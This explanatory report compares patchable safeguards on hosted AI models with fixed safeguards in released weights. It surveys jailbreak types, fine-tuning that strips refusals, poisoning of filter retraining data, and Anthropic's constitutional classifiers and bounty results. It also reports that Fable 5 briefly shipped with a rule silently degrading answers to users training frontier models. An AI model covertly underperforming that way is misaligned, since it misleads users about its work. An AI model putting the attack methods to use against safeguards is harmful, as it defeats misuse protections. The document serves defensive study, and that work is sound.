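# Patchable safeguards behind APIs versus static safeguards in released weights

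## What a provider can still change after launch

Companies release large AI models in two main ways. A hosted model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, runs on servers that its provider controls, and people reach it through an app or an API, the interface by which software sends requests to the model. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model.

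Models behind APIs and models with released weights both usually come with safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as with building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. People get around safeguards with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The most worrying are universal jailbreaks, where one reusable technique works on most harmful requests in a domain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak in every system it attacked, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests.

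When someone discovers a new attack, the provider of a hosted model can patch the model by changing its deployed safeguard to block the attack, but a company that has published weights can do nothing about the copies already on other people's machines. How much this difference matters depends on how quickly providers patch and how well the patches work.

### The path of a request

When a user asks a hosted model for help with growing a dangerous virus, the request goes through much the same stages at every company, though the details differ. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages for a hypothetical developer that has to argue, step by step, that its safeguards keep risk below a fixed level.

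The first place a provider can act is the account. The hypothetical developer checks identities, so that a banned user has trouble coming back under a new name. Real providers also sort their users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model of September 2026, describes a system in which the model refuses more for accounts that look risky, while vetted security researchers and life-science organisations can apply for access to a version that refuses less. A business that builds its own app on the API may send thousands of customers' requests through a single account, so OpenAI lets it attach an identifier to each end user and can then act against one person without cutting off the whole app.

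The next safeguard is a safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. An input classifier screens each request before it reaches the model. The model itself has had refusal training, which makes it decline harmful requests. Refusal training is the only safeguard in the request's path that is stored in the weights.

For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen until a further check clears or blocks it. Output classifiers check the answer, often together with the question. Checking every conversation carefully would be expensive, so OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out those that touch on biology or hacking at all, and a slower reasoning model to examine only those.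 The company also trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, so that one trick is less likely to defeat both.

When a classifier blocks Claude Fable 5 from answering a request, Anthropic's system passes the request to a less capable model, so the conversation can continue.

Finally, a provider can act on its logs. Repeated suspicious requests can lead to an automated review, then a human one, then restrictions or a ban. In the scheme that Clymer and colleagues describe, the worst cases go to the police. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarizes individual interactions and then searches the summaries for misuse that shows only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign.

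### From hours to months

The quickest changes are to parts outside the model. When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a user as possibly trying to produce spam or malware, the company can automatically add instructions mid-conversation to the system prompt, the standing text the model receives with the user's messages. Providers can also suspend accounts or redirect suspicious traffic without new training. OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety* describes flagged accounts that lost access to a coding model and could regain it by joining a programme for vetted users. The company planned to replace most of these account-level checks with checks on each request.

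Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards soon after launching the model in June 2026. The model shipped with a rule that silently lowered the quality of its answers to people who wanted help training frontier language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that users protested, and within days Anthropic replaced the rule with an open handover to a less capable model. The article's author had also been downgraded for asking Fable 5 "What is protein?", but the same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared.

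Retraining a classifier takes longer, depending on the job. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that adds every reported jailbreak to its training data and updates both the model and the classifiers every 24 hours. Anthropic's real overhaul of its biology classifier took "several weeks", according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and tested the result. In its tests, biology questions then triggered a handover to the weaker model about 85% less often.

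That change made the safeguard looser. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, accepting many false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks). It wrote that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. A provider that can correct its safeguards later can start out too strict, whereas a publisher of weights has to get the balance right at release. Discussions of patching tend to focus on attackers and miss this use of it.

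Refusal training is usually the slowest safeguard to improve, because each change requires retraining and retesting the model, and large gains tend to come with a new model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking-related jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI built the set from prompts designed to break earlier models.

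Some weaknesses can't be fixed quickly. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreak severity allows a higher grade when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. Until a proper fix exists, a provider can restrict access to the model or make its classifiers block more of what merely resembles the attack, which produces more false positives.

### What is left in downloaded weights

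Someone who downloads a model gets its refusal training but none of the provider's other safeguards. The publisher has no account to ban and no logs to read. It may offer a classifier alongside the weights, but the user decides whether to run it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that anyone with the necessary technical background can write or adapt the code that runs a model to leave out the filters, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools "trivial" to disable.

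A released model's refusal training stays as it was on the day of publication, and it is open to tampering, which means changing a model's weights to remove its safeguards. The usual method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models then answered dangerous biology questions that the originals tended to refuse. Researchers have tried to train models to resist tampering, but the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites work that undid such training with fewer than 100 examples.

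Refusal training is so easy to remove because it changes what a model does with its knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place, as Kim (2026) explains for policy readers in *The Open-Weight Problem*. Once one person has removed a model's refusals, they can share the modified model, so other attackers don't have to repeat the work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) includes such sharing among the main misuse risks of open weights.

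A sturdier static safeguard is to filter dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Kim summarises an experiment with models of 6.9 billion weights whose developers had filtered out text related to biological weapons. The models scored close to chance on tests of such knowledge, and they stayed well below unfiltered models even after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material. They could still use dangerous information that someone put into the prompt. Results also vary with the method, and Casper and colleagues mention a version of filtering that proved ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Developers also have to filter before training, long before anyone knows how people will attack the finished model.

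A publisher cannot recall a model once its weights are released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that platforms such as Hugging Face can remove a model from their sites, which stops many casual users, but stored and re-uploaded copies remain. The publisher can release a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

Some deployments fall between hosted models and released weights. A company can serve an open-weight model from its own servers, with its own classifiers and logs. For its customers the model is in effect hosted, and the company can patch its filters, but a customer blocked by them can download the same weights and run them elsewhere. Other companies keep the weights to themselves but let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an API. The host can then inspect the training data, an advantage noted in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation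 Models*, and can withdraw the resulting model. This control is far from complete. Casper and colleagues observe that several published demonstrations of tampering went through such APIs. If someone steals or leaks the weights of a hosted model, the provider's safeguards outside the weights no longer protect the copy.

### The asymmetry argument

The contrast has been part of the debate over open models for years. It appears in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), whose authors call the release of weights irreversible and add that developers of closed models can restrict or block access when they see misuse. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) has a longer list of a host's powers: updating filters, revoking access, monitoring use and shutting the system down. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

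1. Every safeguard has weaknesses that its developers do not find before launch.
2. The defender of released weights moves once, at publication. A weakness that someone finds later stays open in every copy.
3. An attacker who holds the weights can test attacks offline without limit, and nobody sees the attempts. An attacker on a hosted model has to send each attempt to the defender, who can record it, learn from it and ban the sender.
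4. Providers of hosted models do patch the weaknesses that come to light, and soon enough to matter.
5. The patches hold, in the sense that an attacker needs substantial new work to get back in.
6. Therefore safeguards on a hosted model protect better over time than the same safeguards on released weights.

The UK AI Security Institute's unbroken run of successful attacks supports the claim about undiscovered weaknesses. A publisher cannot change copies of a model that others have downloaded, so it has only one chance to build in safeguards. The institute also notes that released weights cannot be patched. A careful publisher can reduce the problem by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for harm and measured how dangerous the result was (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Such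 testing lets a publisher look for weaknesses while it can still decide not to release the model, but it does not address those that others find afterwards.

The argument is weakest where it relies on how companies behave. It assumes that providers patch and that their patches hold, and both are empirical claims that could be false. The 2024 paper says only that closed developers can block misuse "in theory". If a provider never reads its logs, its safeguard is static in practice. A provider that blocks each reported prompt word for word, but lets lightly edited copies through, is hardly better off.

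OpenAI's account of its own practice offers some support. The company runs a round-the-clock rapid-response programme and replays old jailbreaks against new models. It reports that before Astra's release, neither the old hacking jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced a successful exploit on the benchmark it used. New searches did find other jailbreaks, and OpenAI added mitigations for them. OpenAI ran this test itself, and the test did not measure how long a jailbreak works for a real attacker before anyone blocks it.

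Even if we accept every premise, the conclusion is only about misuse. Open weights also allow independent research and spread power more widely, and a full case for or against publishing a model has to include those benefits.

### How much of the time an attacker has a way in

Two durations help to compare cases. Search time, S, is how long an attacker needs to find a working jailbreak. Working life, L, is how long the jailbreak goes on working after that. Imagine an attacker who searches for S days, uses the jailbreak for L days until the provider patches it, and then starts again. Each round lasts S + L days, and the attacker has a working jailbreak for L of them. Over many rounds the attacker therefore holds one for this share of the time:

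L / (S + L)

If the durations vary from round to round, their averages replace S and L. The numbers in this table are invented and only show how the formula behaves.

| Search time S | Working life L | Share of time with a working jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 18 days | 72% |
| 7 days | 2 days | 22% |
| 14 days | 18 days | 56% |
| 14 days | 2 days | 12.5% |
| 7 days | no patch | tends to 100% |

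Only the ratio of the two durations matters, so a provider gains as much by halving L as by doubling S. A hosted provider can do either, but a publisher of weights can only increase S, by making the safeguards harder to break before release, which delays the attacker. With a search time of 7 days and no patch, the attacker has a way in for 358 of the first 365 days, or 98%. With a search time of 100 days, the first-year figure would be 73%, and it would climb towards 100% after that.

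The share doesn't measure what an attacker can do with the time. The closest published measure, a model built by Clymer and colleagues, does account for this by converting the hours that red-teamers spend on evading safeguards into an estimate of yearly harm. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly appears, but the estimated risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit because the novices in the model need a long time to carry out a harmful project. A developer that responds within a month is then fast enough. The inputs are illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues note that a month would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days. By the same reasoning, a share of 22% offers real protection against a project that needs months of steady help, but little against someone who needs only an afternoon to ask ten questions. The test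 that Clymer and colleagues propose has the developer patch every 24 hours or after a set number of answered requests, whichever comes first, because otherwise a tester who found a universal jailbreak could work through the whole list of test requests before the first patch.

The formula also assumes one attacker who stops searching once a jailbreak works. With S at 7 days and L at 18, an attacker who keeps searching finds a second jailbreak 11 days before the first is patched, which raises their share of time with access from 72% to 100%. With L at 2 days, continued searching raises it only from 22% to 29%, so fast patching reduces a persistent attacker's access by more than the formula implies. A group can also search faster. If seven equally skilled people search independently, share what they find, and succeed largely by luck, the average wait for the first success falls from 7 days to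 about one. With L at 2 days, they then have access 67% of the time.

Secrecy can lengthen or shorten L, the working life of a jailbreak. Providers can patch only the jailbreaks they know about, so someone who uses one rarely and tells nobody may keep it for a long time. An average over publicly known jailbreaks will therefore underestimate L. But a tester who finds a jailbreak before attackers do and reports it in confidence can reduce L to zero, which is the purpose of the reporting programme Anthropic opened for Fable 5.

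The formula does not account for honest users. A provider could reduce the share to zero by blocking every question about biology, so a low share means little without the accompanying false positive rate.

The formula's largest omission is probably the effect of a patch on the next search, because it keeps S fixed from one round to the next. Suppose L is 2 days and the first search took 7. If the patch catches only the exact attack, the attacker may need just one day to find a working variant, and the share rises to 67%. If the patch also blocks variants and the next search takes 28 days, the share falls to about 7%.

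## The rapid-response experiment of 2024

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was the first direct test of whether a patch can block variants of an attack as well as the attack itself. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, pointed out that attackers had publicly broken supposedly robust safeguards within hours of release. They proposed watching for new jailbreaks and training against each kind after seeing a handful of examples, rather than aiming for an unbreakable filter.

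### Six kinds of jailbreak

The team used six published kinds of jailbreak. In one, a second AI model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. The other five hide the request in a programming or writing task, tell the target that its rules have changed, fill a long prompt with examples of compliance, approach the subject gradually over several turns, or encode the request. The team also made an altered version of each kind to imitate an attacker who adjusts a known jailbreak after a patch. For encoded requests, the team trained the defence on some encodings and tested it on a different one.

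For each kind of attack, the experiment used 100 harmful requests for training, 100 for testing familiar attacks and 100 for testing altered ones. No request appeared in two sets, so a filter could not succeed by memorising topics. The targets were OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama Guard 2, an input classifier from Meta, screened the prompts sent to each model.

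### One example becomes a thousand

A provider that has caught one jailbreak has very little data for retraining a filter. Peng and colleagues addressed this with a step they call proliferation, in which a language model summarises the captured jailbreak's strategy and writes new jailbreaks in the same style for other harmful requests. They ran this step 1,000 times for each kind of attack. Many outputs strayed from the original or contained harmless requests, but enough were usable. Five defences then used the captured and generated examples.

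| Defence | What it does with the examples | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Guard Fine-tuning | Retrains the filter on them | Largest reductions overall |
| Regex | Turns them into text patterns to block | More than 15-fold reduction on familiar attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts | Much weaker on altered attacks |
| Guard Few-shot | Shows the filter the five most similar examples with each new request | Smaller drop on altered attacks than Regex or Embedding |
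| Defense Prompt | Adds a reminder of the model's principles to the user's request | Sometimes better on altered attacks than on familiar ones |

With one example of each kind of attack, the fine-tuned guard cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and of altered attacks by 93.6%, averaged over the three models. Most of the defences improved further with more examples, though the fine-tuned guard had little room to improve on familiar attacks.

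Much of this came from proliferation, the generation of additional attack examples from observed ones. When the team retrained the guard on only one observed example of each kind of attack, about 12% of attacks got through, counting familiar and altered ones together. With 1,000 generated attempts per kind, the figure fell to about 1.3%. Without generated examples, Defense Prompt did better than the fine-tuned guard, but adding them hardly helped it. The number of variants also seems to matter more than the skill of the model that writes them. Swapping the weakest such model for the strongest cut the fine-tuned guard's remaining failures by roughly 40%, whereas going from no variants to 1,000 cut them by almost 90%. A provider can therefore, up to a point, improve a patch by using more computing time.

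These figures allow a rough guess at how much a patch lengthens an attacker's search. Suppose an attacker tries altered versions of a known trick at random. If a patch makes each try about 16 times less likely to work, a search that took 7 days would take about 110. If each successful version works for 2 days, the share of time the attacker has a way in drops from 22% to about 2%. But real attackers don't search at random, and they can drop a trick that has stopped working.

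The effect on harmless requests looked small. All five defences blocked somewhat more of WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT requests that software had filtered to remove inappropriate ones, and the fine-tuned guard showed the smallest increase. This result makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the team had trained the guard on WildChat requests and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. The filtered collection also probably contains few of the borderline questions that a virologist might ask.

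Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, later reran part of the procedure with a newer guard, Llama Guard 4, and used Google's Gemini models to write the variants. GPT and Claude models refused to write jailbreaks, even for a defender. The retrained guard wrongly blocked between 0.8% and 3.2% of harmless requests, depending on the dataset. At those rates, a service with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly block 8,000 to 32,000 of them. Whether a company can accept that depends on whether the filter screens all traffic or only a small, sensitive part of it.

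### What the result depends on

Peng and colleagues gave each defence jailbreaks that had already worked. They assumed that a provider can recognise a harmful answer afterwards, even if it cannot while the model is writing it. This is reasonable for some attacks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that takes a prompt that received a harmful answer, separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, and tries the jailbreak on ten other harmful requests. It identified 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, while flagging 1% of harmless prompts. But the monitor works only after someone has received a harmful answer, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response may be inadequate where one answer can cause substantial harm.

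The 2024 rapid-response experiment counted observed examples, not the hours between a first successful attack and a working patch. The retraining was modest, a single pass over roughly 10,000 to 12,000 prompts. In a company, most of the delay probably comes from noticing the attack, testing the new filter and deciding to deploy it, sometimes under pressure, as with Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

The test attacks also stayed the same after each patch, whereas a determined attacker would try the new filter, see what it blocked and work around it. Peng and colleagues recognised that people who know how the system adapts might design attacks to exploit it. Huang and colleagues report that the adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) had success rates above 90% against defences whose designers had reported near-complete robustness. A retrained filter stays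 fixed until the next retraining, so it has to withstand that kind of attack for at least one patch cycle. The 93.6% reduction on altered attacks is therefore best read as an upper estimate of what one patch achieves against a skilled attacker.

Attackers differ in how much their next attack resembles their last. Piet and colleagues reconstructed ten months of jailbreaks from 2023, using forum posts and the votes on a website where people shared them. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Over the whole period, this frozen detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks and one retrained every week caught 99.7%, at a setting that flagged one harmless request in 1,000. After the first month, the retrained detector labeled its own training data without human help. The jailbreaks that people copied from one another changed slowly enough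 for routine, low-effort updates to keep up.

Even without updates, the frozen detector caught 95.8% of attacks by people who copied old tricks, although weekly retraining reduced its misses from 42 per 1,000 to 3. When Piet and colleagues tried two automated attacks that did not appear in their data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had drawn harmful answers. The study also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it, so its high scores apply to people who copy known attacks.

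The most serious criticism of rapid response is that retraining lets attackers contribute to the filter's training data. Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker who corrupted 1% of that data could make a filter block up to 100% of a chosen type of harmless request, or pass up to 96% of harmful requests. A screening model caught about 90% of the corrupted submissions, and in one test, hardening the variant-writing model against such manipulation removed the effect entirely, but Huang and colleagues expect stronger attacks to get past both defenses. The findings have some practical relevance because they report that Anthropic uses the framework in its production safeguards. Automatic retraining is faster, but it removes the chance for a person to notice a problem with the data.

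### Fixed and evolving defences

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) concludes that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. Vassilev reaches this conclusion by adapting Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) accepts this result for fixed defences but lets the defence change. Suppose there are infinitely many attacks, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the provider blocks attack 1 on day 1, attack 2 on day 2, and so on. The filter misses infinitely many attacks every day, yet each attack eventually stops working for good. This is possible because the missed attack can be a different one each day.

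For a finite set of attacks they prove something stronger. Call an attack open if the current defence does not stop it. The proof needs three conditions:

- In every round of testing, each open attack has at least some minimum chance, ε, of discovery.
- Every discovered attack gets a repair that works.
- Later updates never undo an earlier repair.

An attack then survives one round with probability at most 1 − ε, and t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. With N attacks in total, the probability that any is still open after t rounds is at most

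N(1 − ε)^t

This shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the defence eventually covers the whole set.

If a provider tests one of five attacks at random each day and repairs any that still works, early tests will nearly always find something new. Later tests will increasingly repeat attacks the provider has already repaired.

| Attacks still open | Chance that today's test finds one | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
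| 5 | 100% | 1 day |
| 4 | 80% | 1.25 days |
| 3 | 60% | 1.67 days |
| 2 | 40% | 2.5 days |
| 1 | 20% | 5 days |

The waits add up to about 11.4 days, and the last attack accounts for 5 of them. By the formula, with N = 5 and ε = 0.2, after 28 days the provider can be at least 99% sure it has closed all five.

The work goes much faster if one repair covers a family of related attacks. For example, three of the five attacks might be versions of one trick and the other two versions of another. If finding any version lets the provider block its whole family, the average time to finish falls from 11.4 days to about 3.2. Proliferation is meant to produce repairs of this kind, and the altered attacks in the 2024 benchmark test how far it succeeds.

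Suppose the set of attacks grows. The provider starts with five open attacks and repairs the oldest one each day, but by evening a new one has appeared, perhaps because the provider has added a tool or allowed longer prompts. No attack lasts more than five days, but five are open every evening, and an attacker needs only one. Majumdar and Chavan prove more generally that when the set grows, the defence eventually covers each attack but may never cover all of them at once. The same problem arises with an infinite set, even if nobody invents new attacks, as long as each repair blocks only a finite number of them.

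A fixed length limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, but a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10^94 different prompts of just 20 fragments. Most are gibberish, but even a tiny fraction of them would be too many to find and patch one at a time. The limit therefore helps in practice only if each patch blocks a whole family of related prompts.

The condition that repairs are never undone is also hard to meet, because retraining a filter on new attacks can weaken what it learned before. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) offers some encouraging evidence from a small filter that updates itself when it meets unusual prompts. The filter typically needed two update steps to reach its best performance against a new attack. Throughout the updates, its score on the original kind of data stayed at about 85% on F1, a measure that combines how many dangerous prompts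 a filter catches with how many of its alarms are right. However, that data consisted of ordinary prompts, so the score does not show that the filter still blocked every jailbreak it had learned earlier. Majumdar and Chavan suggest checking this directly. The provider would keep a growing list of past attacks and another of harmless requests, and deploy a new filter only if it blocks everything on the first list and nothing on the second.

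Testing must also continue. The chance of finding a given attack in each round may decline over time, but eventual discovery is certain only if the sum of these chances grows without limit. Suppose a provider loses interest in an old model, so that its chance of finding some attack is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. There is then a 29% chance that the provider never finds the attack.

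Majumdar and Chavan go on to model the attacker's decision. The provider first commits to a rate m at which it finds weaknesses before attackers do, and a rate μ at which it repairs them after a break-in. The attacker sees both and decides how much effort to spend. If v is the value to the attacker of each unit of time with a working attack, r the productivity of the search and c the cost of effort, the attacker gives up when

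m × μ ≥ v × r / c

Quick repair can therefore make up for mediocre testing, and vice versa. In one simulation with invented numbers, a provider allowed break-ins 58% of the time whether it could invest in both testing and repair or only in testing. Being able to invest in both reduced the average time under attack from 0.58 units to 0.25.

The publisher's repair rate is effectively zero for weights that people have already downloaded, so the product falls below any positive threshold, however well the publisher tested before release. The mathematical model overstates the value of an attack here. Taken literally, it makes an attack worth almost any amount of resources, but access to an old AI model loses value as better ones appear.

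## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Peng and colleagues tested quick retraining on a research filter. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers do a similar job in a commercial product, blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published test results for several versions, so readers can follow how it patched and rebuilt the filter.

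### From written rules to a filter

The filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is based on a "constitution", a plain-English list of what it should block and what it should allow. For example, it should block help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. The permitted list keeps the filter from blocking every question that touches on a dangerous subject.

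A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers for each category. The developers multiply these examples by translating them, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They add harmless requests and train an input classifier and an output classifier on the mixture. The output classifier scores the answer while the protected model is writing it and cuts it off if the score gets too high.

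None of this changes the weights of the model that answers the user. To cover a new threat, Anthropic can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain only the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues had also tried training the model itself on successful attacks, but what it learned did not generalize reliably, for instance from ordinary text to computer code.

Unlike refusal training, a separate filter protects only the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms.

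### The bounty and the public demonstration

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It invited 405 people, of whom 183 actively participated, to try to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

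Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold a product with it.

When the team replayed a sample of the bounty attacks, only 16% succeeded against a model with no safeguards, because many participants had reworded the questions so much that the answers were of little use. Refusal training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Most of the protection against these attacks therefore came from the classifiers, which a publisher of weights cannot make anyone run.

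The software developer Simon Willison objected to the bounty's goal, arguing that even a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would reveal worrying gaps. Participants found such partial jailbreaks, and in nine reports they got answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. They illustrate this with an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a project has ten steps and all of them need a detailed answer, the attacker's chance of success is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation probably overstates the filter's protection, since a real attacker can retry a failed question or look for the missing step elsewhere.

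Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a filtered model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants got past at least the first question and together spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

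According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four needed at least 33 hours, averaging 50. Unlike a real attacker, they had feedback from an automated grader on whether each answer was detailed enough.

Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, so the demonstration measured how long a fixed filter can resist many motivated attackers. The universal jailbreak found at the end would have kept working without a patch.

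### Patches in days, redesigns in months

Anthropic put the classifiers into production in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, at first covering only biological weapons. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a constitution with a third category, for uses that may be legitimate but could also help an attacker. The company also added slower monitors that look for jailbreaks after the conversation. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a reward of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak.

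The safeguards report includes a direct test of patching. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from the earlier bounty and split them by date. It expanded the older half into training data using proliferation, the variant-writing step from the 2024 experiment, and retrained the classifier. The success rate of attacks in the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, although putting it into production could take days.

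The patch raised the filter's false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, so it blocked about one more harmless question in every 28. Anthropic thought more examples of harmless biology would probably fix this.

As in the 2024 experiment, the attackers had no chance to adapt to the new filter, so the 20-fold reduction is an optimistic estimate of how it would perform against attackers who can. The same caution applies to the classifier that Anthropic retrained for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

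Anthropic expected that it could often adjust a classifier within 1 to 10 days, but that attacks exposing a fundamental weakness might require weeks or months of redesign. It forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available 10% to 20% of the time, or less. This share is L / (S + L). If such a jailbreak works for 5 days before it is patched (L), the next one must appear 20 to 45 days after the patch (S) for the forecast to hold. The forecast excludes secret jailbreaks, but Anthropic considered it unlikely that an attacker would find or buy one well before the company heard of it.

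*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards. The testers had more access than ordinary attackers, including access to unprotected models and the classifiers' scores. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found, but it responded to one sophisticated universal jailbreak by restructuring the safeguard to deal with the whole class of attacks.

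### The rebuilt filter of January 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces the main weaknesses of the older filter to its use of separate input and output classifiers. The output classifier examined answers without the questions, so it could miss an answer whose harmful meaning depended on the question. The input classifier could miss requests whose purpose became clear only once the model began to reply.

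Attacks of this kind also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of advanced science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and 32% under another. Cunningham and colleagues found little reassurance in this, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic first replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question. This was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. The next version used a lightweight classifier to screen everything and sent only the suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to a more accurate one. The final version does the first screening with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. The probe adds almost no compute because the model produces that activity anyway.

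In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts per serious jailbreak | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 53,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
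| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 113,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then accurate one | 5 in 569,000 | 114,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 in 198,000 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in added compute is large and well supported. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a compute overhead of roughly 1%, down from 23.7% a year earlier. Some of the reduction came from newer underlying models and better engineering.

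The final design refused 0.05% of real traffic, about a third less than the older design in the table, which refused 0.073%. Anthropic's summary gives a larger drop in false positives, 87%, because it compares the new rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused. On a service with a million requests a day, 0.05% means 500 refusals, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the external classifiers did.

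The small number of serious jailbreaks makes it harder to estimate how much more robust the filter became. If the final design were no better than the old one, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs taken together. Testers found 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, and if these designs were no better than the old one, a gap that favourable would arise by chance about 4% or 5% of the time. At face value, the results suggest that attackers needed a little over twice as many attempts per serious jailbreak on the newer designs. The comparison is rough because Anthropic changed some of the questions, the rewards and the models between rounds.

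The time that successful attackers reported spending did not rise steadily with each new design. Four universal jailbreaks of the old design took 27 hours on average, and the only one that testers found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The only serious jailbreak of the final design, which was not universal, took 30 hours.

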